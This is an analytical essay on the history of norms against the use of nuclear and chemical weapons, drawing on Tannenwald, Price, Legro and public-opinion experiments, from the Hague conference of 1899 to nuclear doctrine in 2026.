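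Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that the country should explore options related to nuclear weapons, and President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station some of its nuclear weapons in Poland. Several NATO members already host American nuclear weapons and say this complies with the NPT because the United States keeps control of them. Many of the treaty's non-nuclear members object.

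Neither government has left the treaty. In January 2023, President Yoon Suk-yeol said that South Korea might build its own bomb if the threat from the North grew. The United States kept it from doing so with a joint declaration that made the American promise to defend South Korea with nuclear weapons firmer and gave Seoul a larger part in planning for their use. Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT in the same declaration.

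## Why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Unlike Ukraine, the countries that have shown this restraint kept their weapons and continued to improve them. The usual explanation is deterrence, since a government that fires a nuclear weapon can expect one in return. Deterrence explains the restraint between Washington and Moscow well from the late 1950s, when Soviet forces were becoming able to strike American cities. It explains restraint against enemies without nuclear weapons much less well. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using the bomb, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using it.

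Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that a norm against using nuclear weapons first is a necessary part of the explanation. She does not claim that the norm is the only cause or that it explains most of the record, but she thinks some government would probably have used the bomb during the Cold War without it. She adds that countries without nuclear weapons have repeatedly attacked countries that had them. China fought American troops in Korea, Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991. Perhaps these governments counted on the norm to protect them, but they may also have thought the stakes too small for a nuclear reply. Tannenwald's evidence comes from American records, so it cannot establish their reasons.

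### Three effects of one norm

Tannenwald distinguishes three effects of norms. The familiar one is the regulative effect, in which a rule stops people from doing something they would otherwise do. In March 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States could not use an atomic bomb "in the present state of world opinion". He wanted to change that opinion, but meanwhile it limited what he could recommend.

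A norm also has constitutive effects, meaning it shapes the categories people think in and their idea of who they are. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable effect. This definition puts a small nuclear shell in the same category as the hydrogen bomb, even if its blast is closer to that of a very large conventional bomb. A remark by John Sununu, the conservative White House chief of staff during the 1991 Gulf War, illustrates the effect on identity. Asked about small nuclear weapons, he reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that".

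When a norm focuses attention on one kind of weapon, it can have the side effect of making other kinds look more acceptable, which is called a permissive effect. In the Gulf War, the American-led coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast officers compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. The coalition also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water supply, and many civilians later died of disease and deprivation. Officials remarked at the time that they could do as much damage as a nuclear weapon without raising the same moral objections. A norm against nuclear use may therefore save fewer lives than its supporters assume.

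To find out whether the norm influenced decisions, Tannenwald looks for what she calls "taboo talk" in minutes, memoirs and interviews. Officials may weigh the disapproval that using the bomb would bring, or they may say that using it is simply wrong. Only the second suggests that they accept the norm itself. She chose four wars in which American leaders had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation, so deterrence alone could not explain the outcome.

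### Japan and Korea

In 1945 few officials had doubts about the bomb, and those who did, rather than its supporters, had to justify themselves. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo in March, killing 80,000 to 100,000 people, more than the Hiroshima bomb killed immediately. In surveys soon after the war, about 86 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings.

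President Truman seems to have changed his mind about using atomic bombs earlier than most. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he stopped further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He then refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs and insisted that only the president could decide to use them.

Chinese troops entered the Korean War in November 1950 and drove back the American-led forces, and for a time outright defeat looked possible. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 but could do little harm to the United States with it. Truman and his advisers discussed using atomic weapons on and off for a year and privately decided against it.

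Truman's top military advisers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave practical reasons for not using the bomb in Korea. The stockpile was small and might be needed in Europe, Korea offered few good targets, and if the bomb failed to win the war, it would no longer frighten anyone. Political concerns also influenced them. A State Department official warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and that using it would seriously harm the United States even if it achieved the same military results as ordinary bombing. When Truman let slip at a press conference that its use was under consideration, the British prime minister hurried to Washington. Asian and African officials asked whether Americans would use such a weapon only on Asians.

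Officers who favoured using the bomb saw plenty of targets, while those who opposed it saw hardly any. A research group working with the American command reported in March 1951 that many large targets existed but that the troops were not trained to attack them with atomic weapons. Exercises that autumn confirmed how hard it was to find massed enemy soldiers in time. Tannenwald suggests that Truman's dislike of the bomb had slowed preparations for using it on a battlefield, and that the emerging norm therefore caused part of the practical obstacle. That is plausible, but an officer who found no targets would also have opposed using the bomb, and the records do not show whether the opposition or the judgment about targets came first.

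When President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, he thought atomic weapons were a cheap way to end the Korean War. The American stockpile had grown from about 250 bombs in 1949 to nearly 1,200, so scarcity no longer mattered. Seven times that spring, the National Security Council discussed using them. Eisenhower agreed with Secretary of State Dulles that "somehow or other the tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, and he told his advisers to judge the bomb by cost and military effect, as they would any other weapon.

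These minutes are some of the best evidence for the norm because the two men were speaking in private, disliked the restriction, and had good reason to deny that it existed. But the minutes also show the norm's limits. In May 1953 the council approved a plan for a major atomic attack on China if the peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches. The norm had made Eisenhower hesitate and delayed him. The war ended after China accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether he would have carried out the plan.

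### Vietnam and the Gulf

Vietnam is harder to explain if norms do not matter, because the United States lost the war without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had mattered very little. Officials did fear that China would send troops, as it had in Korea, and that the United States might then feel forced to use nuclear weapons on a much larger scale. The Joint Chiefs thought this risk was smaller than civilian officials did, and advised in March 1964 that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese advance.

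Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, both objected to nuclear weapons on moral grounds. McNamara said that he privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use them first, although official policy in Europe depended on the threat of first use. At a conference in 1997, he denied that world opinion had influenced the decision over Vietnam and said that using nuclear weapons was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. He may have said this thirty years later to protect his reputation, but a 1967 staff memorandum that was not written for the public listed ways to speed up the war and described the nuclear option as "virtually unthinkable".

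In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, described some imaginary weapons to State Department planners. In each, a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles, so the target would suffer ordinary damage. In one version the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected every version. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, whatever its effects. If he reported their views fairly, they were not weighing how much destruction the weapons would cause, though they may have weighed other consequences.

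In early 1968 North Vietnamese troops besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, and General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington closed it down because they feared the press would find out. Rumours spread anyway, and they caused such an outcry that the White House issued angry denials.

President Nixon had no scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for heavy attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge antiwar protests that October. He later wrote that using nuclear weapons or bombing dikes would have caused an uproar at home and abroad and spoiled his efforts to improve relations with Moscow and Beijing. Tannenwald concludes that other people's beliefs constrained him although he did not share them. Duck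 Hook is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the crowds were protesting against the war as a whole and Nixon also dropped the plan's conventional attacks.

By 1991 American officials were defending the norm. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defense secretary that the two of them should not even think about using nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. But the United States had nearly a thousand nuclear weapons on ships in the region, and his government let Iraq believe it might use them. Secretary of State James Baker called this policy "calculated ambiguity".

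The Gulf War is weaker evidence for such a norm than Vietnam, because the United States was winning easily with conventional weapons. Tannenwald replies that it had such good conventional weapons partly because nuclear ones had become unacceptable. Her argument has some merit, but armies want accurate weapons for many other reasons. She also describes the desert as a favourable place to use small nuclear weapons, but Powell recalled in his memoirs that a study he ordered found it would have taken many of them to seriously damage a single Iraqi armoured division.

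### A norm the American government opposed

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) traces the norm against using nuclear weapons mainly to protest movements, the United Nations and governments without nuclear weapons, and shows that American officials resisted it for most of the 1950s. The nonproliferation norm, by contrast, had the backing of both the United States and the Soviet Union, which fits the usual pattern of powerful states getting the rules they want.

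The protests grew out of fear of fallout, which spread through Japan, Western Europe and North America after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. By then scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in milk and animal bones. Groups such as Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament marched and petitioned, and some activists sailed into test zones. They persuaded many people to think of the bomb as a poison, more like gas than a large explosive. From the mid-1950s, most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first.

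The Eisenhower administration fought back by trying to make small nuclear weapons normal. In a policy paper of October 1953, it told the armed forces to treat them as available for use like other munitions, and in December 1954 NATO adopted plans to use them first against a Soviet invasion. Dulles argued in speeches and articles that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was false, because new warheads could hit chosen targets without spreading harm widely. He made the same argument in private meetings, which suggests that he was not only trying to frighten Moscow. The government also watched peace groups and hid what it knew about radiation. In one of the private meetings, in May 1957, Dulles noted that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, thought the weapon wrong on religious grounds, and said that the United States could not disregard such opinions.

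He failed. In 1958 Eisenhower told him that up to two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed the policy of threatening nuclear retaliation. That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused nuclear testing, and in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere. Newly independent countries won a majority in the UN General Assembly and from 1961 passed resolutions calling nuclear use a crime against humanity. The United States voted against these resolutions, but later accepted a nuclear-free zone in Latin America and in 1978 promised not to use nuclear weapons against most countries without them.

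Governments, as well as popular movements, shaped the norm against using nuclear weapons. Vannevar Bush, an American official, drafted the phrase from which "weapons of mass destruction" derives in 1945, and Truman's custody rules treated the bomb as different from other weapons before there was any mass movement. The Soviet Union promoted the Stockholm petition of 1950, which drew a reported 500 million signatures, because it wanted to discredit a weapon in which the Americans were ahead. Tannenwald grants that chance also mattered, writing that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the norm might have developed quite differently or not at all.

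The United States was a critical state in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, since a norm against nuclear use means little if the strongest nuclear power ignores it. Yet the norm grew for about a decade while American leaders rejected it. They gave way because they depended on people who believed in it for votes, bases and alliances. A government that depended less on foreign goodwill and did not face elections would have felt less of this pressure. Soviet leaders never used the bomb in Afghanistan, and in 1982 they promised not to use it first. But Tannenwald admits that their beliefs are hard to know, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993. Avner Cohen, the historian of Israel's nuclear programme, thinks that moral reluctance as well as prudence restrained Israeli leaders in the 1967 and 1973 wars.

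### Prudence, precedent and tradition

Sceptics can explain much of this record without a taboo. Even when an enemy had no nuclear weapons, American leaders had to consider its allies, and a wider war with China was a real danger in both Korea and Vietnam. Nuclear weapons may also have been less useful than their enthusiasts believed. In a 1967 study for the Pentagon, four scientists, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, found that using them in Vietnam would bring no decisive advantage against troops scattered in forests. They also found that large American bases would be much better targets than those troops if the other side ever got such weapons from its allies.

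Fear of setting a precedent could be enough to stop even a selfish government from using nuclear weapons. The United States can usually win without them, so it gains from a world in which nobody uses them, and using one might encourage others to do the same. Tannenwald finds little sign of this reasoning in the 1950s, when officials talked far more about public revulsion. This reasoning became more common in the 1960s, once officials expected more countries to get the bomb.

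In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul attributes non-use to a tradition, which he places between a taboo and bare calculation. Paul argues that each time a government refrained, it added to this tradition, and later leaders kept to it largely because breaking it would damage their country's reputation. He rejects the word taboo because nuclear states openly plan to use these weapons in some circumstances, and people do not plan to do what they find unthinkable. Sagan has also preferred the term tradition, which he bases on prudence and worry about precedents. Tannenwald answers that officials used the word taboo and felt a moral obligation, which prudence alone would not produce.

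Whether non-use is a tradition or a taboo affects what would happen if a state broke it. A tradition loses much of its force once broken, because it rests on an unbroken record, but a taboo can survive a violation. Tannenwald draws a comparison with child abuse by Catholic priests, which horrified people no less after they learned how often it had happened. If Paul is right, a single nuclear strike that went well for the attacker could make the next one much easier, whereas on Tannenwald's account it might produce disgust and a stricter rule.

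On the American evidence, Paul's term fits Eisenhower and Nixon, who saw breaking the norm as a drawback they might have accepted, but not McNamara, Rusk or Cohen's audience, some of whom refused even to discuss that trade-off. But planning for nuclear war in Europe continued throughout, so using nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion of West Germany was never unthinkable, and Rusk made an exception for that case.

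### What the public would accept

Researchers later tested whether ordinary citizens shared the taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave a representative sample of Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. The story compared a nuclear strike with a conventional one, and the researchers varied each strike's chance of destroying the site. When both had a 90 per cent chance, about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to 39 per cent when the conventional strike's chance fell to 70 per cent, and to 51 per cent when it fell to 45 per cent. Most of those who objected worried about setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies, and few treated nuclear use as unthinkable.

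Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), based on a survey of American adults from July 2015. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades and loses 10,000 soldiers. The president must then choose between marching on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 more Americans, and dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, 56 per cent preferred it to the march. When it would kill two million, 48 per cent still did. About 67 per cent preferred a conventional air raid that would kill 100,000, so using a nuclear weapon instead reduced support by about 11 percentage points.

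| Study | Situation | Share preferring the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues | Nuclear strike no more effective than conventional | 19% |
| Press and colleagues | Nuclear strike twice as likely to succeed | 51% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear strike kills 100,000 Iranian civilians | 56% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear strike kills two million | 48% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Conventional raid kills 100,000 | 67% |

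Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), and found many people in all four countries willing to support a nuclear strike that offered a clear military advantage. Joshua Schwartz, writing in Lawfare, describes surveys in the United States and India that varied which country dropped the bomb. Support ranged from 37 to 54 per cent even when a foreign country did it, and people were no more critical of an allied or partner country than of their own. This evidence counts against the idea that foreign outrage would punish an attacker, though in all his scenarios the target had no nuclear weapons.

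Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented stories strip out real political stakes, so they instead used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons in an experiment before the 2016 election. Respondents to an invented story also don't hear a bishop, general or allied prime minister argue against the strike. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from the Stanford centre where Sagan works, later research found that Americans' views shift with the arguments they encounter in press reports. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports a series of experiments using versions of the Iran story, also finds that much depends on context and on the person's character and politics. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how the public would react in a real crisis, but they show that many people's aversion is weak enough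 for a good military argument to overcome it.

### Does public opinion bind leaders?

Defenders of the taboo often reply that citizens do not decide when to use nuclear weapons. *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post about an early version of the Syria experiment, made this point. It noted that almost nobody in either American party had seriously proposed a nuclear attack on Iran, although some policymakers had favoured preventive nuclear war fifty years earlier. *Nuclear Shibboleths* criticises the survey research on theoretical grounds and doubts that we can learn much from it about why states have refrained from using nuclear weapons or whether they will continue to.

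Some direct evidence suggests that elites are more cautious than the public. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined declassified records of war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. Michal Smetana and colleagues later surveyed British members of parliament and found them less willing than citizens to support a nuclear strike.

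But Tannenwald's own cases only partly support this reply. Eisenhower and Nixon had little personal objection to the bomb, and other people's opinions largely held them back. If those opinions are as changeable as the experiments suggest, a president like them might find that a frightened public supports using it. The reply works better for McNamara and Rusk, whose restraint came from conviction. It also works for the fear of losing allies, which doesn't depend on American public opinion. If Johnson had used nuclear weapons at Khe Sanh and Japan had closed its bases in response, losing them would have been a bigger problem for him than a few months of public anger at home.

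The average view among officials may also mislead. Since Truman, the president alone has had the authority to order an American nuclear strike. Advisers can argue against the order but cannot legally veto it. Truman's arrangement kept the bomb away from generals who wanted to use it in Korea. It also means that whether the president accepts the norm against using nuclear weapons matters more than whether everyone else in the government does, and voters choose presidents mostly for other reasons.

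### Threats, testing and new doctrine, 2022 to 2026

Russia has tested the norm more seriously than any other state since the Cold War. President Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on a special alert days after invading Ukraine in February 2022. That September, as his army was losing ground, he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that he was not bluffing. American officials later reported that Russian commanders had discussed when they might use a small nuclear weapon. The United States privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and President Xi Jinping of China publicly opposed using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. In November the Group of 20 large economies, which includes Russia, declared both inadmissible.

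Russia did not use the bomb, but no one can say how much the norm contributed. Russian troops were spread along a long front with few good targets on the Ukrainian side, and the United States had threatened to punish nuclear use. China's objection may have mattered most, since Russia depended on Chinese trade, though Beijing could have objected from self-interest as easily as from principle. Russia's nuclear threats still made Western governments slower to send certain weapons. In November 2024 Russia widened its published conditions for nuclear use to include a conventional attack by a non-nuclear country backed by a nuclear power, which plainly describes Ukraine.

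The treaties that developed alongside the norm are also ending. New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did too, but President Trump called for a new and better treaty. New START did not forbid the use of nuclear weapons. Its end matters to the norm against use mostly because, in Tannenwald's account, decades of arms control accustomed officials to thinking of nuclear weapons as different from other weapons.

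Nuclear testing helped create the norm against using nuclear weapons, because fallout first turned people against the bomb. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, which left other governments unsure what the order meant.

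In August 2026 American officials described a change in doctrine that recalls Dulles. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon plans to give small nuclear weapons and limited strikes a larger role, while possibly reducing some missions of its long-range forces. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, said he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises that do not threaten the country's survival. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands the strategic forces, said the purpose was to make opponents less likely to use such weapons.

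Correll's explanation shows that officials still feel they must present nuclear weapons as a way to prevent their use, which Eisenhower's officials were reluctant to do. The guidance is more worrying because of the weapons it would make available. Truman's commanders in Korea lacked trained crews and suitable bombs, which gave people who disliked the idea of using nuclear weapons a practical reason to refuse. A president with accurate, low-yield weapons already in the region would not have that reason. In 1957, Dulles promised warheads that could spare civilians, but most had not yet been built. Now that they exist, a government could argue that a small strike on soldiers or a buried bunker breaks none of the moral rules that made people object to the bomb, and the experiments suggest that much of the public would agree.

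## How poison gas came to be banned, 1899 to 1997

The norm against poison gas has gone further than the norm against using nuclear weapons in one respect, because the United States and Russia have destroyed every chemical weapon they declared, while the great powers have kept their nuclear arsenals. It may still look weaker than the nuclear norm, since armies have used gas many times after governments first promised not to. The rule against gas took almost a century to lead to this disarmament, and for most of that time it covered only use.

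### A ban on a weapon nobody had

In 1899 Russia called the other powers to a peace conference at The Hague. Russia was still a farming country and feared what industry would do to armaments, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*. The conference failed to limit arms, but it wrote down the laws of land war, including a ban on poison and poisoned weapons. In a separate declaration, most of the powers agreed not to use "projectiles the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

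No army had gas shells when the 1899 Hague conference banned their use. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The United States refused to sign. One of its delegates, the naval strategist Alfred Mahan, thought that choking soldiers was no crueller than torpedoing a ship at night and drowning the crew. He also reported "a certain disposition" at the conference to treat the American view as odious, so gas shells had begun to acquire a stigma before any had been made.

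The rule against poison was much older. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* traces its first written form to a Franco-German treaty of 1675, and delegates at The Hague adopted the rule with no real discussion. One explanation for the rule is that medieval kings, whose rivals often poisoned their food, had a personal interest in making poison shameful. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, argues that the norm against chemical and biological weapons grew out of this older taboo against killing by treachery and by invisible means.

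Gas was easy to condemn as a kind of poison, but people did not automatically think of it as one. The delegates of 1899 banned poison and gas shells in separate documents, and the United States accepted the rule on poison but rejected the one on gas. Neither decision would make much sense if the poison rule had been thought to cover gas shells.

### Where the stigma came from

In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Richard Price (1995) asks why chemical weapons carry a stigma when so many other new weapons, some of them more destructive, do not. He takes his method, genealogy, from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. It starts from the suspicion that the reasons people now give for a moral rule may have little to do with how the rule began. Price therefore follows the arguments about gas from one conference and war to the next, examining which features of the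 weapon people treated as decisive, who benefited from that description, and which arguments governments gradually stopped making in public.

Price concludes that the taboo rests on meanings that people happened to attach to gas. An almost careless promise in 1899 gave later governments a precedent. The association with poison made gas seem underhand. And because the European powers treated rules of war as a mark of civilised nations, using gas became a sign of barbarism, at least when the victims were also considered civilised. He rejects explanations based only on the nature of the weapon, including the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum's suggestion that humans have inherited an aversion to gas.

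Price's method is better at showing how gas came to be seen as illegitimate than how often that view stopped commanders from using it. Fear of retaliation, doubts about the weapon's value and the habits of armies are competing explanations for their restraint.

### Gas in the First World War

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let about 150 tonnes of chlorine drift over the French lines. Cylinders are not projectiles, so the attack arguably complied with the wording of the Hague declaration. The German army also had a practical reason to use cylinders, because it was short of shells. Germany publicly argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with howitzers.

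The declaration seems to have slowed the Allies for a while. France and Britain at first forbade their armies to fire shells filled with phosgene or prussic acid. France allowed phosgene only in February 1916, when Verdun seemed about to fall, and first used prussic acid on the Somme that July. The head of the French chemical services said in 1919 that the army had held these shells back until Germany fired similarly toxic gas shells. Price cites him but warns against trusting such post-war accounts too much.

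By 1918 the armies had released roughly 124,000 tonnes of gas. The usual estimates are about 1.3 million casualties and 90,000 deaths, though the Russian share is largely guesswork. By those figures, gas caused about 1% of the war's military deaths. After the first few months both sides could retaliate, but they kept using gas.

### Propaganda for gas that helped to ban it

After the war, chemical companies in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs against German imports, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive. Both exaggerated what gas could do. A *New York Times* headline of March 1921, based on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, announced a poison that would kill anyone touched by three drops. Opponents of gas were spreading the same stories, so almost nobody contradicted the claims. Price, in a 2013 post on the blog The Duck of Minerva, adds that people particularly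 feared gas attacks on cities from the air, which made gas something like the first weapon of mass destruction.

The campaign backfired. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and forbid only its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored them and proposed a complete ban on first use. The other delegations agreed, partly because they thought they were only repeating the Hague declaration and the Treaty of Versailles, which had banned German gas. They also noticed that the ban would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. When public feeling against gas later threatened the gas lobby's plans, the president of the American Chemical Society blamed it on hysteria and propaganda.

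The Washington treaty never took effect, because France objected to its submarine rules and did not ratify it. But its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which came out of a conference on the arms trade. The Americans had proposed banning gas exports. Countries without a large chemical industry objected that this would leave them defenceless against countries that had one, and the conference agreed instead to ban the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

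Most governments that joined added reservations saying that the protocol would not bind them towards a country that broke it. In practice they had promised only not to use gas first, and they could keep making and storing it to retaliate. The protocol provided for no inspectors or penalties. A country's main protection against a gas attack was a stock of its own, which poor countries did not have.

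Two of the most important military powers were late to ratify the protocol. Japan did not do so until 1970 and the United States not until 1975, although American diplomats had proposed the ban. In the Senate debate of 1926, Senator David Reed complained that the protocol would stop Americans from using gas against "the next savage race with which we find ourselves in war". He said soldiers would have to shoot or bayonet such people instead of blinding them with gas for an hour and disarming them.

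### Ethiopia and "civilised" war

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and began using mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, in December. Italian aircraft first dropped it in bombs and later sprayed it over soldiers, villagers and their animals. Estimates of the amount run to several hundred tonnes, and a Soviet estimate put the casualties at about 15,000. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, which Ethiopia had joined in 1935. The League of Nations had already imposed weak economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion. It did not strengthen them in response to the gas, and it lifted them in July 1936.

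Price and Tannenwald connect this to the norm's origins. The Hague declaration applied only to wars between the countries that had accepted it, and Price and Tannenwald argue that those countries saw themselves as the civilised world. This restriction is weak evidence for their argument, because treaties of the time often bound their members only towards one another, and China, Persia, Siam and the Ottoman Empire all sent delegates to The Hague.

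Politicians' statements about gas are more revealing. In 1919 Winston Churchill, then Britain's war minister, wrote that he was "strongly in favour of using poisoned gas against uncivilised tribes", though he mostly had in mind gases that would not kill. Reed made his remark in 1926. Price and Tannenwald also quote an Italian claim that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". That claim seems to come from a July 1935 newspaper, before the invasion, so it shows how Italians justified the war more than how they justified using gas.

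Spain's army dropped mustard gas on Moroccan rebels in the 1920s, but neither side used lethal gas in the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39. When newspapers reported that government troops had used tear gas, the Nationalist rebels replied that they had gas too but would not break international law. Britain sent diplomats to warn both sides that using gas, even in reprisal, would have grave consequences. Price notes that governments meanwhile ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China.

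A simpler explanation for much of this record is that gas works best against people who have no masks and no gas of their own, and in the 1930s most of those people lived in colonies and poor countries. American officers drew no lessons from Ethiopia because they saw gas there as "a weapon of opportunity against a totally unprepared enemy in a colonial war". This explains why Italy and Japan used gas, but not why tear gas in Spain worried the British government so much more than poison gas in China. Price's explanation accounts better for that difference, although Spain was also much closer to Britain.

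### Why European armies held back in the Second World War

After Ethiopia, many people expected gas attacks from the first day of the next war, and Britain gave masks to almost everyone. Yet neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe. The worst accident came at Bari, Italy, in December 1943, when German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard gas meant for retaliation. More than eighty servicemen died from exposure to the gas.

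Germany's restraint did not extend to people who could not retaliate. It murdered Jews and others in enormous numbers with carbon monoxide and prussic acid, the same poison that France had fired on the Somme. Even so, Germany's non-use of gas in battle became an argument for the norm. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, a speaker said that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them, though according to Price, nobody in the room knew why he hadn't.

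Fear of retaliation is the most obvious reason. In May 1942 Churchill warned that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany had begun making tabun by then, a nerve agent far deadlier than mustard gas, and eventually produced about 12,000 tonnes. Its experts wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. By the summer of 1944, Allied bombers could reach almost any German city, and Germany could do much less in return.

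The record of other wars shows how far fear of retaliation can explain the use and non-use of gas.

| War | Could the other side reply with gas? | Was gas used in battle? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany against France and Britain, 1915–18 | Yes, within months | Yes, by both sides |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Hardly | Yes |
| Germany against Britain and its allies, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
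| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | Only weakly | No |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Hardly | Yes |

Four of the six wars fit the view that states refrain from using gas when they fear retaliation. The First World War could also fit if German commanders hoped to win before the Allies caught up with Germany's chemical industry. The Pacific war is harder to explain this way. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, and that the United States had no retaliation to fear. Their claim about retaliation is too strong for most of the war, since using gas in the Pacific might have led Germany to use it in Europe, but that danger ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945.

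In 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the Japanese. President Roosevelt, a firm opponent of gas, had died a few weeks earlier, and propaganda had made many Americans more willing to see it used on the Japanese. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) takes Marshall's proposal as evidence that a taboo restrains a person much less when it conflicts with another norm, in this case Marshall's duty to protect his own soldiers, who were dying in large numbers. Japan surrendered before the United States acted on the proposal.

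### Was gas simply not worth using?

Soldiers never agreed that poison gas was useless, although some writers argue that governments ban only weapons they don't need. Gas depends on the wind, burdens supply lines, and does much less harm to troops with good masks. But American officials acknowledged in the 1920s that the United States "would undoubtedly give up a material advantage" by abolishing gas warfare. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American landing troops on D-Day, wrote afterwards that even a light sprinkling of gas on Omaha Beach could have made him lose his foothold.

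In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro looks at what armies believed. He compares three kinds of warfare that Britain and Germany both had reasons to limit in 1939: gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of cities. Each side could retaliate in kind in all three, and a treaty that Germany had joined in 1936 also protected merchant crews from submarines. Only the restraint on gas lasted through the war.

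Legro attributes the difference to organisational culture, meaning a military service's beliefs about the right way to fight. The German army believed in fast offensives, and gas had a reputation for slowing an advance and poisoning ground the attackers wanted to cross. British army officers saw gas as an unpleasant speciality left over from the trenches. Neither army prepared seriously to use it first. German submarine officers, by contrast, wanted to sink merchant ships, and British bomber commanders believed bombing could win the war.

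Price and Tannenwald ask why gas frightened governments more than firebombing or submarines did, and they attribute the difference to the norm against gas. In their view, legal and moral opposition between the wars kept gas out of ordinary training and planning, so the norm caused the lack of preparation that later looked like a practical obstacle. German sources give this view some direct support, since they list international law as one reason chemical weapons got low priority for resources. Tannenwald makes the same kind of argument about Korea, where crews had no training for atomic attacks on troops.

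The two accounts overlap, and Legro does not dismiss the ban. But Price's account has trouble explaining submarine warfare. Sinking merchant ships without warning was also illegal and shocking, and Germany abandoned the rule against it within months. A law against a weapon seems to have lasted when the officers who would have used the weapon already disliked it. In terms of the norms model, the army's acceptance of a norm may have mattered more than the cabinet's.

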